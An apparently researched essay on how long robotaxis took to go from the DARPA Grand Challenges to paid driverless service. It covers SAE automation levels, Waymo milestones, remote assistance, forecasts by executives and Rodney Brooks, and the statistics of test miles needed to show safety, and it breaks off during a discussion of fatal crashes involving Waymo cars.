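# From the DARPA Challenges to Paid Robotaxis: How Long Testing Took and Why

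## The terms and the dates

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with nobody at the wheel. Histories of the robotaxi in the United States usually begin with three races for unmanned vehicles that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held in 2004, 2005 and 2007. No vehicle finished the first race, but five completed the second, a 132-mile desert course, in October 2005. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and made it a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

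Fifteen years passed between a car that could cross a desert and a car that a member of the public could hail. The technology may have been unfinished for most of that time. Or it may have worked fairly early, and the remaining years were spent proving that it was safe, handling rare situations, getting permits, winning over passengers or finding the money. The answer also matters for forecasts of other machines that use AI in the physical world. Forecasters disagree about whether all such machines will face a long wait after they first work, as new drugs go through years of trials after chemists have made them.

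### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Many ordinary cars can hold their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead. These features are called driver assistance, and the person at the wheel is still the driver because she has to watch the road the whole time and step in when the software gets something wrong. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within set limits, including watching the road.

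The industry takes its vocabulary from standard J3016, published by SAE International, an association of engineers, which sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. The US Department of Transportation has adopted the same levels (ANSI, 2018). Levels 1 and 2 assist the driver, and SAE has called them "Driver Support Systems" since a 2021 revision, according to the trade magazine Assembly. The standard itself, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), keeps the name "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the software does all of the driving. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take the wheel on request. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, nobody has to be ready as long as the car stays within its limits. A Level 5 car could go anywhere a competent human can drive.

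The levels describe how responsibility is divided between the driver and the software, not how much the software does. A Level 2 car may steer itself down a motorway for an hour without a touch from its owner, but it is still only assisting, because the owner is responsible for noticing if a lorry ahead brakes.

A Level 4 car's operating domain, or "operational design domain" in the industry, is the set of places, road types, speeds and weather conditions it was built for. (ACT Research, a transport analysis firm, reproduces the SAE definition.) These domains can be small. When Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, riders could travel only between approved stops such as the Luxor hotel and the Topgolf driving range (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's Las Vegas service covered 24 square miles in October 2026, according to Waymo's blog.

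An operating domain can also shrink. Waymo had wanted to drive on freeways since 2009 and first offered riders driverless freeway trips in November 2025 (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). A year later, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other states too, but kept testing there with "trained autonomous specialists" at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

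Those specialists are what most people call safety drivers, trained people who sit at the wheel during tests and can take over. Driverless operation means driving on public roads without one, and Waymo calls such miles "rider-only". A robotaxi service that is open to the public may still use safety drivers. Motional, a competitor of Waymo, put its robotaxis on Uber's app in Las Vegas in March 2026 in what its chief executive called a "supervised service phase" (Major (2026), in *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*). Tesla's 2025 service in Austin, Texas, is harder to classify. According to Fortune, its safety drivers sat in the front passenger seat, so strictly speaking nobody was at the wheel. But they were within arm's reach of it and their job was to intervene, so it seems more sensible to count those rides as supervised tests with paying customers.

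An edge case is a rare situation that the makers of a system did not build or test it for, but people use the term loosely. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) gives as examples of unusual situations a couple on unicycles and a car coming the wrong way down a narrow street. Baron reported that in 2025 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, applied "edge case" to a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped school bus with its lights flashing and its stop signs out. Stopped school buses are common in America, and every learner driver has to know the rule about them. Perhaps some detail of the angle or the timing was rare. Either way, a system said to have only edge cases left to solve could be nearly finished or could have quite basic gaps.

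### The milestones

Most of the dates from 2009 on come from Waymo, the company that did the driving. Its timeline gives the years, and two of its posts give exact days. Waymo (2023) dates the first driverless ride on a public road to October 20, 2015, and Waymo (2020) announced the Phoenix opening on October 8, 2020. Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) adds that a few hundred selected customers had been riding without safety drivers since the summer of 2019. The dates below for the driverless tests of 2017 and the San Francisco fares of August 2023 are the ones usually given, but Waymo's timeline lists neither event.

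| Date | Event | Anyone at the wheel? |
|---|---|---|
| March 13, 2004 | First DARPA Grand Challenge, in the Mojave Desert | No, and no passengers |
| October 8, 2005 | Second Grand Challenge, on a desert course | No, and no passengers |
| November 3, 2007 | DARPA Urban Challenge, in mock city traffic on a closed air base | No, and no passengers |
| 2009 | Google's self-driving car project begins | Safety driver |
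| October 20, 2015 | Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rides alone through Austin | No |
| Late 2017 | Waymo starts driverless tests on public roads near Phoenix | No |
| Late 2018 | Waymo One, a paid ride service, opens in Phoenix | Safety driver |
| Summer 2019 | A few hundred selected Phoenix riders get driverless rides | No |
| October 8, 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the Phoenix public | No |
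| August 2023 | Waymo begins to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco | No |
| November 2025 | Waymo's driverless rides extend to freeways | No |
| September 14, 2026 | Waymo opens in Las Vegas, its fifteenth city | No |

The count of fifteen cities combines two reports. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) reported a total of 14 on September 1, and CNA's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* reported the next opening two weeks later. A year earlier, Fortune had counted five. Waymo therefore added two thirds of its cities in the last twelve months of a history spanning more than two decades.

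### Ten years, or forty

The fifteen-year figure is the time from the second DARPA race to the Phoenix opening, and by coincidence it is exact to the day. Other start and end dates give very different figures.

A longer count might start in 1986, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a computer-driven van called Navlab, or in 1995, when cars from American and German laboratories made long motorway trips with computers doing most of the steering. The Phoenix opening came 34 years after the first date and 25 years after the second. A shorter count might run from the start of Google's project in 2009 to the first paid driverless rides. Waymo wrote in October 2020 that it had been giving such rides "for the last year", so this count comes to about ten years.

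The end date can also be set later. Waymo began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco nearly 18 years after the 2005 race. National coverage has still not been reached, more than 21 years after that race and about 40 after Navlab. Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas in a country with hundreds, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) points out that it does not fully cover any city it is in. The end could also be when a robotaxi service first makes a profit in a city. That would be a good test of whether the business works, but outsiders cannot easily date it, because Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, reports Waymo's results together with those of its other young businesses.

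The motorway trips of 1995 showed that a computer could steer for hours, but they are a weak starting point because a person sat at the wheel throughout and dealt with whatever the computer could not. The cars in the 2005 race had no one at the wheel, but they met almost no traffic. Only the Urban Challenge of 2007 had unmanned cars giving way to one another at junctions, so a strict count could start there and give just under 13 years. The end date is less likely to be 2019, because a sale to the public means more than rides for a few hundred chosen customers who had signed non-disclosure agreements. A sale to the public need not be nationwide, just as a drug is on the market once pharmacies may sell it, even if some don't stock it. Fifteen years is a fair figure on these grounds, and 13 or 18 would be defensible.

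### Help from a distance

Some people would deny that the wait ended in 2020, or that it has ended at all, because robotaxis still get help from humans. The 2021 revision of the SAE standard added terms for two kinds of help, and one of its drafters told SAE International (2021) that this was one of the more important changes. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the car over a data link. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information it has requested or suggests a path when the software cannot choose one. A car might stop behind a van and send a picture to an assistant, who replies that the van is parked and that the car may go round it, which the car then does under its own control.

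A remotely driven car isn't driverless in any meaningful sense, since a person is still driving it. When Waymo's Phoenix service opened, nobody watching remotely could take over and drive the car in an emergency, according to Newser's *Waymo Launches Fully Driverless Ride Service* (2020), which drew on the Associated Press.

Remote assistance is harder to classify. An automated driving system has to be capable of the entire driving task "on a sustained basis", according to the standard that ANSI quotes. The sceptic argues that if a car would sit behind the parked van indefinitely without a human's answer, the human is doing part of the driving, and the part that is hardest for software. A company could open a service years before its software was finished and use staff to handle what the software couldn't. On this view, the launch date reflects how many assistants the company was willing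 to pay more than it reflects the state of the technology.

A car that receives remote assistance is still driving itself, just as a taxi driver who radios the office to ask about a closed road is still driving the taxi. The driver is the person or system that has to prevent a collision in the next second. That is a person when there is a safety driver or a remote driver, but with remote assistance it is always the car, which must still be able to stop safely by itself if the data link fails.

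The reply seems right about safety. A fleet that uses remote assistance still has to be safe without relying on human reflexes, and years of testing were supposed to establish that it was. The sceptic has a better case on cost. If each assistant could look after only two or three cars, most of the money saved on drivers' wages would go to paying assistants, and the service might never cover its costs outside a few rich cities. Remote assistance is therefore a fairly strong reason to move the end of the wait from October 2020 if the end means a business that can spread, but little reason to move it if the end means the first public sale of driverless rides.

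### Total lag and testing lag

The total lag, here fifteen years, is the time from the first convincing demonstration of a technology to its sale to the public. The testing lag is the part spent showing that the system was safe enough and getting permission to use it, rather than making it work. The question is how much of the fifteen years was testing lag. If most of it was, makers of other machines that act in the physical world have reason to expect a long wait even after their machines work. If the testing lag was short, the main lesson is that driving was harder than it seemed from the desert race.

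Finding a car's faults is difficult to separate from measuring its safety because the same test drives serve both purposes, and no company records the two separately. When a safety driver takes a car around Phoenix for a day, engineers get a list of faults to repair and a day's evidence about how safe the car is.

Testing lag probably accounts for only part of the five years between Steve Mahan's ride in 2015 and the Phoenix opening, because Waymo also did a lot of engineering in that time. Mahan rode in a small prototype with a top speed of 25 mph. The minivan that opened the Phoenix service ran on a later generation of the technology, which Waymo described as "significantly more sophisticated". Nearly all of the five years would count as testing lag if the 2015 car was already as capable as the engineer who arranged the ride believed. He wrote in 2016 that he had been confident it could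 handle "even the most challenging situations" (Waymo).

The period from the summer of 2019 to October 2020, a little over a year interrupted by the pandemic, looks more like pure testing. The cars were already carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel, but Waymo limited those rides to between 5 and 10 percent of its total in 2020 and collected feedback from riders who had agreed not to talk about the experience. The testing lag after the first driverless ride was therefore roughly one to five years, though this leaves out any evidence of safety the engineers gathered before 2015.

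The wait in new cities has become short. Waymo spent some months checking its system on local streets before it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Freeways, however, took sixteen years from the first ambition to the first public ride, and Waymo lost access to them within about a year. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the California DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them back. Waymo has to repair the software, which is engineering, and then satisfy the regulator that the repair works, which is testing. An outsider who sees only the date the ban ends will not know how long each took.

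## Demonstrations and the forecasts drawn from them

How much of the wait for robotaxis was testing lag depends largely on how well the cars in the DARPA races could already drive. The winning teams' detailed published accounts make it fairly easy to see what the cars did and which parts of ordinary driving the organisers left out.

### The three races

DARPA held the first race in March 2004 on a 142-mile desert course, with a ten-hour time limit and a $1 million prize. Fifteen vehicles qualified. The most successful one traveled 7.3 miles, according to Sebastian Thrun in *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*, before it went off course in a hairpin bend and got stuck on an embankment.

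In October 2005, 23 vehicles started on the 132-mile course and five finished, though the fifth took longer than the ten hours allowed. All but one of the 23 got further than the best vehicle of 2004. The winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg that Thrun's team at Stanford University had fitted with sensors and computers. It finished in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds, at an average of 19.1 mph (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006, *Stanley*).

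The task was narrower than the distance suggests. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 points along the route, with the width of the permitted corridor and a speed limit for each stretch. DARPA had also announced that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could drive the whole course. When a faster vehicle caught up with a slower one, officials paused the slower one so that the other could pass it as a stationary obstacle. The only competitor Stanley encountered was standing still when Stanley passed it.

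The Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes an 85 km final in which the cars had to obey California's driving rules among other moving vehicles, including rival robots and cars with professional drivers. Of the 89 teams that registered interest, 36 reached the qualifying event. DARPA had planned for 20 finalists but admitted only 11, mainly because it worried about the people in the traffic cars.

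Six of the 11 vehicles finished. Two of the others froze, one at an intersection and one at the entrance to a traffic circle. Two more were eliminated after incidents with buildings, and the fifth after a collision with a robot going the wrong way. Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, won.

### How Stanley drove

Stanley's software estimated the car's position, speed and tilt a hundred times a second. It combined data from satellite positioning, a compass, motion sensors and wheel rotation using a Kalman filter, a standard way to merge noisy measurements into one best estimate. When the satellite signal dropped out, the software treated the car as moving in the direction it pointed and cut the speed to 10 mph. In one test on a paved road, the car went 1.3 km without a signal, and the position estimate was off by 1.7 m at the end.

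Five lasers on the roof scanned the ground ahead, and the software mapped it as a grid of small squares. Under the basic rule, a square contained an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 cm. At first, the software marked 12.6 percent of drivable ground as blocked, because an error of less than half a degree in the estimate of the car's tilt could make flat ground look like a wall.

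Thrun and colleagues noticed that the error grew with the time between the two measurements. They replaced the fixed rule with a probabilistic one, which reports an obstacle only if

P(|z₁ − z₂| > δ) > α

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two heights, δ is the threshold and α is the required level of confidence. The variance of the height difference grows in proportion to the time between the measurements, so two readings far apart in time are weaker evidence of an obstacle. The team tuned the settings on recordings of a human driving only over clear ground. The share of drivable ground that the software marked as blocked fell to 0.002 percent.

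The lasers could find obstacles up to about 22 m ahead. That was enough for 25 mph, but the team estimated that the car would have to reach 35 mph to complete the race, so it added a colour camera. The software learned the colours of ground that the lasers had just found clear, then looked for the same colours up to 70 m ahead. It used the camera only to set the car's speed. If the camera showed no clear road within 40 m, the car slowed to 25 mph.

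DARPA's file already gave the route, so the planning software only had to choose how far to the left or right of it to drive. Ten times a second it compared possible shifts, some gradual and some as sharp as the car could manage without skidding. It scored each one for hitting obstacles, leaving the corridor and straying from the middle of the road. Rocks and bushes mostly lie at the sides of desert roads, so a car that keeps to the middle avoids most of them without detecting them. A separate rule then set the front wheels:

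steering angle = ψ + arctan(k·x / u)

In this rule, ψ is the angle between the car and its path, x is the distance from the front wheels to the path, u is the speed, and k is a constant. When x is small, it shrinks exponentially, so the car returns smoothly to its path.

All this worked well enough to win, but the stream of laser data stalled 17 times during the run. The stalls put obstacles on the map that did not exist, and the car swerved four times to avoid them. One swerve took it 10.7 m from the centre of the corridor. In the desert the car lost some time, but on a two-lane road, a swerve that wide to the left would have taken it across the oncoming lane and off the far side.

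### How Boss drove

Boss had more sensors than Stanley, including a spinning laser unit that covered every direction to 70 m and two movable pods above the front doors for looking down side roads. The team relied mainly on lasers and radar because it thought direct measurements of distance and speed were more useful than camera images, which held more information but were harder to interpret. The software used these measurements to build a model of the world that consisted mainly of a map of fixed obstacles, a list of moving vehicles, and the car's own position on the road.

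The planning software had three layers. The top layer chose the streets, much as a satnav does, and allowed for blocked roads and slow manoeuvres such as U-turns. The middle layer decided when to change lanes, whose turn it was at an intersection, and what to do when something went wrong.

The bottom layer chose the exact path. It set several targets side by side, a fixed distance down the lane, and computed a smooth path and a sharper one to each. It computed each path by starting from a stored guess, simulating where the car would end up, and correcting the guess until the simulated car reached the target. It then picked the path with the best score for clearance from obstacles, closeness to the middle of the lane and smoothness.

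This is recognisably the design of a modern robotaxi, but the mock town had no pedestrians or cyclists. DARPA supplied a map of the road network a day in advance, the human drivers were professionals taking part in a test, and Boss drove no faster than 30 mph. Even so, someone who saw Boss wait its turn at a junction could reasonably have thought that the design only needed refining.

*Motion Planning in Urban Environments* (Ferguson, Howard and Likhachev, 2008) reported that Boss had driven itself for just over 3,000 km, which an average American driver covers in about two months. Campbell, How and Murray, who had taken part in the race, drew on that experience in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* to set out long-term research problems that remained unsolved.

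### Google's early drives

Thrun started Google's project in 2009, and Chris Urmson, who had been technical director of the Boss team, later led it. The team's first target was to drive ten 100-mile routes on public roads in California without help from the safety driver. It had completed all ten by autumn 2010. Google announced around that time that its cars had covered 140,000 miles, on routes that included Lombard Street in San Francisco and a circuit of Lake Tahoe.

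These drives took place in real traffic, so they are better evidence than the Urban Challenge. But the engineers knew the routes in advance and could try again after a failure. Suppose a car needs help at random, once every 100 miles on average. Its chance of completing a 100-mile route without help is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent, so it would need about three attempts per route. Such a car could complete all ten routes within weeks and still be far from safe without a driver.

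A single ride is even weaker evidence. Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's AI team from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that a friend who worked on Google's self-driving project had arranged a ride for him in about 2014. The car drove him around Palo Alto more or less perfectly, and he concluded that the product was close to ready.

A car that fails on average once every 50 miles will complete a ten-mile ride without a fault 82 percent of the time, while one that fails once every million miles will do so almost every time. The second car is 20,000 times as reliable, but a passenger who takes one ride in each will probably notice no difference.

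### What was missing in 2007

The lasers on Boss could detect a person-sized object at the kerb. On a city street, the software also has to work out whether the object is an adult, a child or a postbox, because an adult or a child might run into the road. Programmers had tried for decades to write rules for recognising objects in images, with limited success.

Deep learning does not use such rules. A network with many layers of simple units adjusts itself on a large number of labelled pictures until it gives the right labels, and can then label new pictures. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that the components of deep learning came together after some thirty years of slow progress and unexpectedly beat many other approaches to computer vision. That happened around 2012, five years after the Urban Challenge.

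A car has to predict what other road users will do as well as recognise them. The desert courses had no moving traffic, and in the mock town a robot could mostly assume that other vehicles would stay in their lanes and take their turns. On a public street, a pedestrian looking at her phone may step off the kerb, and the car has to brake early enough in case she does, without stopping for everyone on the pavement. Engineers now train neural networks to estimate where each road user is likely to go, which takes far more recorded traffic than anyone had in 2007.

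In late 2025, Waymo's cars still did not always predict correctly what other vehicles would do. Brooks describes a delivery to his house on a steep street in San Francisco, where a large truck stood facing uphill with a nine-foot load sticking out from its lift. An empty Waymo car came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked at it until it backed away, and it tried twice more. He thinks any human driver would have seen that the truck would leave uphill, and would have turned round. The car eventually did so, and he suspects that a remote assistant told it to.

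So at least the first seven of the fifteen years were spent mainly on development. Even if regulators had approved every application in 2008, there would have been no robotaxis on the streets of San Francisco, because no car could yet recognise people there. Robotaxis needed deep learning, though a slow shuttle on a closed campus might have managed without it.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Most prominent forecasts of the 2010s were too early about when driverless cars would arrive, including forecasts by people developing the technology. Urmson, who had led the work on Boss and was by then running Google's project, said in a 2015 talk that his elder son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years. He said that he and his team were committed to making sure his son would not need one. The table gives some other well-known forecasts.

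| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo invited members of the public in Phoenix to ride in April 2017, with a safety driver |
| Nissan, August 2013 | Several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | Nissan sold only driver assistance |
| BMW, July 2016 | A fully automated car in series production by 2021 | BMW sold only driver assistance |
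| Ford, August 2016 | A car with no steering wheel in a ride service by 2021 | No such car; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | The drive did not take place |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis on a large scale in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 |
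| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None |

Brin's forecast was the closest. It was right, with a few months to spare, if riding with a safety driver counts as using a self-driving car, but about three years too early if the car must have nobody at the wheel.

Musk's more recent forecasts have also fallen short. According to Brooks, Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla's Austin fleet would grow from about 30 cars to 500 by the end of the year, but by November the plan was only to double it. He had also wanted Tesla to open in six more cities in 2025, but it opened in none of them.

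People remember these forecasts partly because they failed, so the table is a biased sample. Brooks's chart of 20 predictions by industry executives, which he compiled in 2017, may have the same bias. Eighteen of them had come due by the end of 2025, and he counts all eighteen as failures. Brooks is a strict judge, since he does not count a car that gets remote assistance as self-driving. But a more lenient judge would still count most of the forecasts in the table as failures. Ford, for example, had no robotaxi in 2021, with or without remote assistance.

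### Brooks's predictions

Brooks published his own dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He expected no driverless taxi service in a major American city before 2021, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours. He expected such a service in 50 of the country's 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028, and one that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere within its area no earlier than 2032.

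Many readers thought this very pessimistic at the time. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks concludes that his predictions as a whole, which also cover robots and space travel, have held up well and were if anything a little too optimistic.

That verdict is too generous for two reasons. The first is that a "no earlier than" prediction is hard to get wrong, since a forecaster can build an excellent record by naming a late enough date for everything. Brooks predicted that freeway lanes where driverless cars communicate and drive close together would come no earlier than 2024. He marked this as settled in January 2024, although he knew of no plans anywhere to build the infrastructure for such lanes.

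The other reason is that Brooks's dates for the taxis themselves look too late. Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, just before the earliest date he had given for a much more restricted service. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032 or later. He does not count this as a miss, because remote staff still help the cars, every few miles by most guesses, though the companies do not publish a figure. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his update from the summer of 2026, contrasts the cars with his own company's warehouse robots, which have no remote staff.

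A car that gets remote assistance is still driving itself, even though companies in 2018 were promising cars that wouldn't need it. Brooks was therefore about eight years too pessimistic.

In the same update, Brooks relaxes his standard to allow remote assistance and declares the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and could not see it growing fivefold in 2027. By mid-September 2026 Waymo was in 15 cities, so it needs to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50. That would still be very fast, and the loss of the freeways makes it harder, so he will probably be right, though his prediction was less certain than he thought.

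Even so, Brooks's forecasts were much better than the executives'. He credits this to distinguishing between things that move at different speeds, such as research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment. He thinks people see one moving fast and assume the others will keep up.

### From demo to product

Karpathy uses the term "march of nines" for his more specific explanation of the gap between a good demonstration and a product. A system that works 90 percent of the time has its first nine and makes a good demo. Reaching 99 percent takes about as much work again, and so does each further nine. He estimates that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years.

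The gap between a demonstration and a product is widest where failures do the most harm. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but a car's mistake may kill someone. Karpathy thinks self-driving is still unfinished because the fleets are small and depend on remote staff, and he uses the example to argue for longer timelines for AI in general.

Stanley's test record shows that the early nines of reliability can come quickly, with a gain of perhaps two in nine months. In December 2004, Thrun and colleagues measured an average of about one mile between failures that forced a human to intervene. By July 2005 the average was 20 miles, and Stanley had no such failures in the last 418 miles before the qualifying event that September.

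American drivers go very roughly half a million miles between police-recorded crashes. Miles between crashes and miles between interventions are different measures, since many interventions would not have prevented a crash. But the comparison suggests that Stanley, even on an empty road, was still about a thousand times less reliable than an ordinary driver.

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, can take longer than the last even if it needs the same amount of repair work, because engineers can only repair the failures they find. A car that fails every 20 miles will fail about ten times in 200 miles of driving, but one that fails every 100,000 miles has to drive about a million miles to fail ten times. This driving is as much development as testing, and a larger fleet or a good simulator shortens the time it takes.

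Karpathy's account therefore does not show that the forecasters forgot about testing, since they may instead have misjudged how hard driving is. If they had overlooked only testing and permits, companies should have had finished cars on the due date, waiting to be tested or approved. Ford and Nissan had no such cars. When Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, Texas did not require a state permit for driverless cars, but Tesla still kept an employee in the front seat, which suggests that it did not yet trust the car.

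General Motors' subsidiary Cruise postponed its launch in July 2019, saying that it needed many more test miles, both to improve the car's performance and to validate its safety. Cruise did not say how much of the delay came from each.

Waymo's recent record also suggests that people mainly misjudged how hard driving is. At the start of 2026, Brooks listed five new cities that Waymo had promised for the year, and Waymo had opened ten by mid-September. Once Waymo had a working system, its promises about new cities became reliable, and even cautious. If testing and permits were the main source of surprise, Waymo should have fallen behind on these promises too, because each new city needs some of both. This evidence is limited, since Waymo may announce a city only when most of the preparation is done, and checking a proven system in a new city is a much smaller job than proving it safe for the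 first time.

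## Statistical theory: how many miles proof requires

Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death in about 92 million miles. A typical American driver would need about 7,000 years to cover that distance, so a company trying to show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do has to measure a very rare event.

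In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many test miles it would take to prove self-driving cars safe. They concluded in *Driving to Safety* that developers could not "drive their way to safety", because no test fleet could cover the distance before the cars went on sale. Ten years later, their conclusion holds for some kinds of harm but not others.

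### The zero-crash formula

Suppose that a car has fatal crashes at an average rate of r per mile, and that every mile carries the same risk regardless of what happened on the others. The chance of driving one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n such miles in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is very small, this is almost exactly

P(no fatal crash in n miles) = exp(−rn)

A useful test is one that a car no safer than a human driver would rarely pass. So let r be the human rate, and find the distance at which the chance of a clean run falls to 5 percent:

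exp(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3.0 / r

At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance, n, is 275 million miles. If a car drives that far without killing anyone, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below the human one. This means that a car no safer than the average human driver would pass the test at most one time in 20, not that there is a 95 percent chance that the car is safer.

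The choice of 95 percent confidence is a convention. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent for components, according to Kalra and Paddock. At that level, 64 million miles would be enough, while 99 percent would require 422 million. The human death rate also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, so 173 million miles without a death would have been enough to show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars had a lower rate.

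A test with no deaths at all is the easiest case. If the car has k fatal crashes, the tester has to work out how often a car at the human rate would have k or fewer:

exp(−rn) × (1 + rn + (rn)²/2! + … + (rn)ᵏ/k!) = 0.05

One fatal crash raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, two to about 578 million, and three to about 711 million. A fatal crash during the test doesn't show that the car is worse than a human driver. A car twice as safe as the average driver would still have at least one fatal crash in 275 million miles about 78 percent of the time, and would then need a longer test.

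### Proving a small improvement

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to meet two stricter targets. One was to estimate a car's death rate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Random counts vary by roughly their square root, so an estimate based on x deaths has a relative margin of error of 1.96/√x. Reducing that margin to 0.2 requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the car caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers.

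The other target was to prove that a car is safer than human drivers when it is in fact 20 percent safer. The tester then has to distinguish 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles from 1.09. With h for the human rate and s for the car's, the distance is

n = s × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − s))²

The 1.645 limits the chance that a car no better than a human driver will pass the test to 5 percent. The 0.842 gives a car that is 20 percent safer an 80 percent chance of passing. Together they require 11 billion miles of driving, in which human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer car about 99. Without the 0.842, the test would need only 5 billion miles, but the safer car would fail half the time, and people would continue to die in crashes while it was retested.

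To turn miles into years, Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, a larger fleet than any company they knew of had. The fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year. It would need 12.5 years for the zero-crash test, 400 years to estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, and about 500 years to prove a 20 percent improvement. Proving a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years.

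Proving that a driverless car is slightly safer than a human driver takes billions of miles, the figure often quoted for proving that it is safe. Proving a large improvement takes hundreds of millions, which is still far more than any company had driven by 2016. For example, a car whose death rate is 80 percent below the human rate has about an 87 percent chance of passing a test that allows at most two fatal crashes in 578 million miles.

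### Counting commoner harms

Peter Bishop of Adelard, a safety consultancy, suggested on an engineers' mailing list that testers might count crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, pointed out that driverless cars would still have them. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles without a crash would be enough, a distance a hundred cars could drive in a year.

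Google's cars had already had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, so they could not have passed his test, though seven of the 11 were too minor to report to the California DMV. Minor crashes are also a poor basis for comparison, because robotaxi companies have to report any contact that causes damage and human drivers often don't. Drivers don't report 60 percent of their property-damage crashes to the police, according to a federal estimate that Waymo cites.

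Crashes that set off an airbag or badly hurt someone are a better choice because they are harder to overlook and still much more common than deaths. The table applies the zero-crash formula to them, using the human benchmarks Waymo publishes for the areas where its cars drive. The last column assumes 4 million driverless miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, and its total three months later was 271.3 million.

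| Harm | Human benchmark, per million miles | Miles without such a crash for 95% confidence | Time for RAND's 100 cars | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 2 weeks | Under 2 days |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 1 month | 3 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 8 months | Under 4 weeks |
| Death (national rate, 2013) | 0.0109 | 275 million | 12.5 years | 69 weeks |

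Waymo's cars have had some crashes of every kind in the table, so proof requires more miles than the table lists. But the company has driven about 19 times the 14 million miles in the third row, and it reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the benchmark. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation for a difference that large, so any remaining doubt about serious injuries is about whether the benchmark is fair.

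Bishop's argument is much stronger for serious injuries than for dents. Speed and the angle of impact largely determine whether a crash injures or kills, so a fleet that rarely causes serious injuries should rarely cause deaths. Waymo's cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so they could be as deadly only if each of those crashes were about 20 times as likely to kill as a human driver's. This is possible, but nothing known about the crashes suggests it. Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers, though this is inferred from injuries rather than measured directly.

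### What Waymo's miles establish about deaths

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes that involved Waymo cars, none of which appears to have been Waymo's fault. The earliest, which the online incident tracker Humanoid Liability dates to January 19, 2025, was a collision in San Francisco between an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported.

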